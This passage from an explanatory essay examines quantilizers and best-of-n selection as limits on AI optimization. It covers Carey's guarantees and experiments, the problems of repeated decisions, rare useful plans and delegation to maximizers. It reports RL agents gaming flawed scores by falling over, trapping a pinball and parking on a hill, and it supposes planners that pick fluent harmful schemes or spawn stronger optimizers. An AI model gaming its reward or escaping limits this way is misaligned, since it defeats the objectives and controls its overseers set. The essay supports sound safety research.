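The proof also requires that hidden harm never be negative, meaning that the score never misses a benefit. If the score can miss benefits, the hidden benefits of some actions may offset the hidden harms of others, so that the base distribution looks harmless on average, and the quantilizer may keep only the harmful actions. Carey proves that the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefits grow. If neither benefits nor harms are limited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

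Repeated decisions cause another problem, which MIRI mentions and a comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* illustrates with daily stock trading. If each day's harm depends only on that day's trades, the 1/q bound still holds for the total harm. But a crash might require ten days of coordinated trades. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day could make that sequence up to ten billion times more probable, for the same reason that stepwise selection lets tree search reach less probable outputs.

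Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, the true goal was for a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Another used the points in a pinball game, where a player can cheat by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The third rewarded a car for being far to the right, when the true goal was to reach the finish line quickly. Agents trained with reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks: the robot fell over, the ball stayed trapped and the car sat on the right-hand hill.

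Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the true goal in all three tasks. The only quantilizer that did much better than a network imitating all the human demonstrations was the one with q = 0.01 on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one to which the guarantee applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Carey's quantilizers were networks trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal distribution, and errors in the approximation can break the guarantee. In a reply to a reader of its newsletter, the research group Forethought still calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-n avoids this difficulty for short answers from a language model because it needs no further training. But an agent that acts over weeks can't try out a hundred complete plans in the real world and keep the best,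 so it would have to rely on predictions of their results.

### Useful plans may be rare too

The main objection to quantilizers, which Soares's defender also raised about diffusion planning, is that staying close to what people normally do excludes unusual successes along with unusual disasters. Suppose an AI has learned from surgeons who remove tumors with scalpels. A laser might remove the tumor better, and dissolving the patient in acid would remove every cancer cell. Both are improbable under the base distribution, and the acid would get the better score if the score counted only remaining cancer cells.

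Let r be the probability of a useful new plan under the base distribution and d the probability of a disaster that scores higher. Drawing n = 3/r samples gives a 95% chance of finding the useful plan at least once. The chance of drawing the disaster is about 3d/r, as long as this is small. If the useful plan has a probability of one in a million and the disaster one in a billion, three million samples carry a 0.3% risk of disaster. If the two are equally probable, the risk is 95%. The risk therefore depends on how much rarer disasters are than useful plans, and changing n can't improve that ratio.

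Turner asks whether any suitable base distribution and cutoff exist. A distribution that makes every possible plan equally probable would contain hardly any useful ones. Another critic assumed a distribution that favors plans with short descriptions, and argued that choosing the top one in a million is then about as dangerous as perfect maximization over all plans that fit in 20 bits. The critic considered quantilizers a failure because a short computer program can specify a powerful strategy. That argument is weaker for a distribution based on human behavior, because people don't act out random short programs.

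For many tasks, the best 1% of what a skilled person would do is good enough, so little capability is lost. With enough samples, language models can also produce useful answers that they rarely write, as in Wu and colleagues' graph-coloring test. The objection matters most for tasks that nobody has managed before, which is also where people most want a more capable planner.

### From strings to plans

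Best-of-n avoids gibberish because language models rarely write gibberish. Harmful plans may not be as rare. A scheme to manipulate a market can be as fluent as an honest business plan, and people have written both. The model's probabilities measure how typical a text is, so they protect against harmful plans only to the extent that such plans are unusual.

Consequences can also be far more extreme than the text that leads to them. MIRI considers an agent that solves its task by building a maximizer to do the work, and says a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is bizarre under its base distribution. But programmers routinely solve problems by running optimization software, so not all delegation would be bizarre under a distribution based on their behavior. The limit of 1/q would still apply to the decision to delegate, but not to how hard the new system searched.

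Planning systems also need a lower failure rate than text generators, even though the same selection limit applies to both. A reader can discard one garbled answer in 10,000 and ask again, but a planner that causes one irreversible disaster in 10,000 decisions is probably too dangerous to use.

Grace's comparison applies best to planners that draw proposals from a learned distribution and select among them only moderately. The reward-model experiments support Soares and Turner on what happens when a search is both strong and unrestricted, because they found scorers that rate gibberish above good answers. They don't show whether capable agents will run such searches over plans. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent increasing amounts of planning time and comparing its predicted results with the actual ones. If more planning time led the agent to overestimate its results by more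 and choose plans that were less probable under its original model, it would be moving toward the maximizers Soares described.
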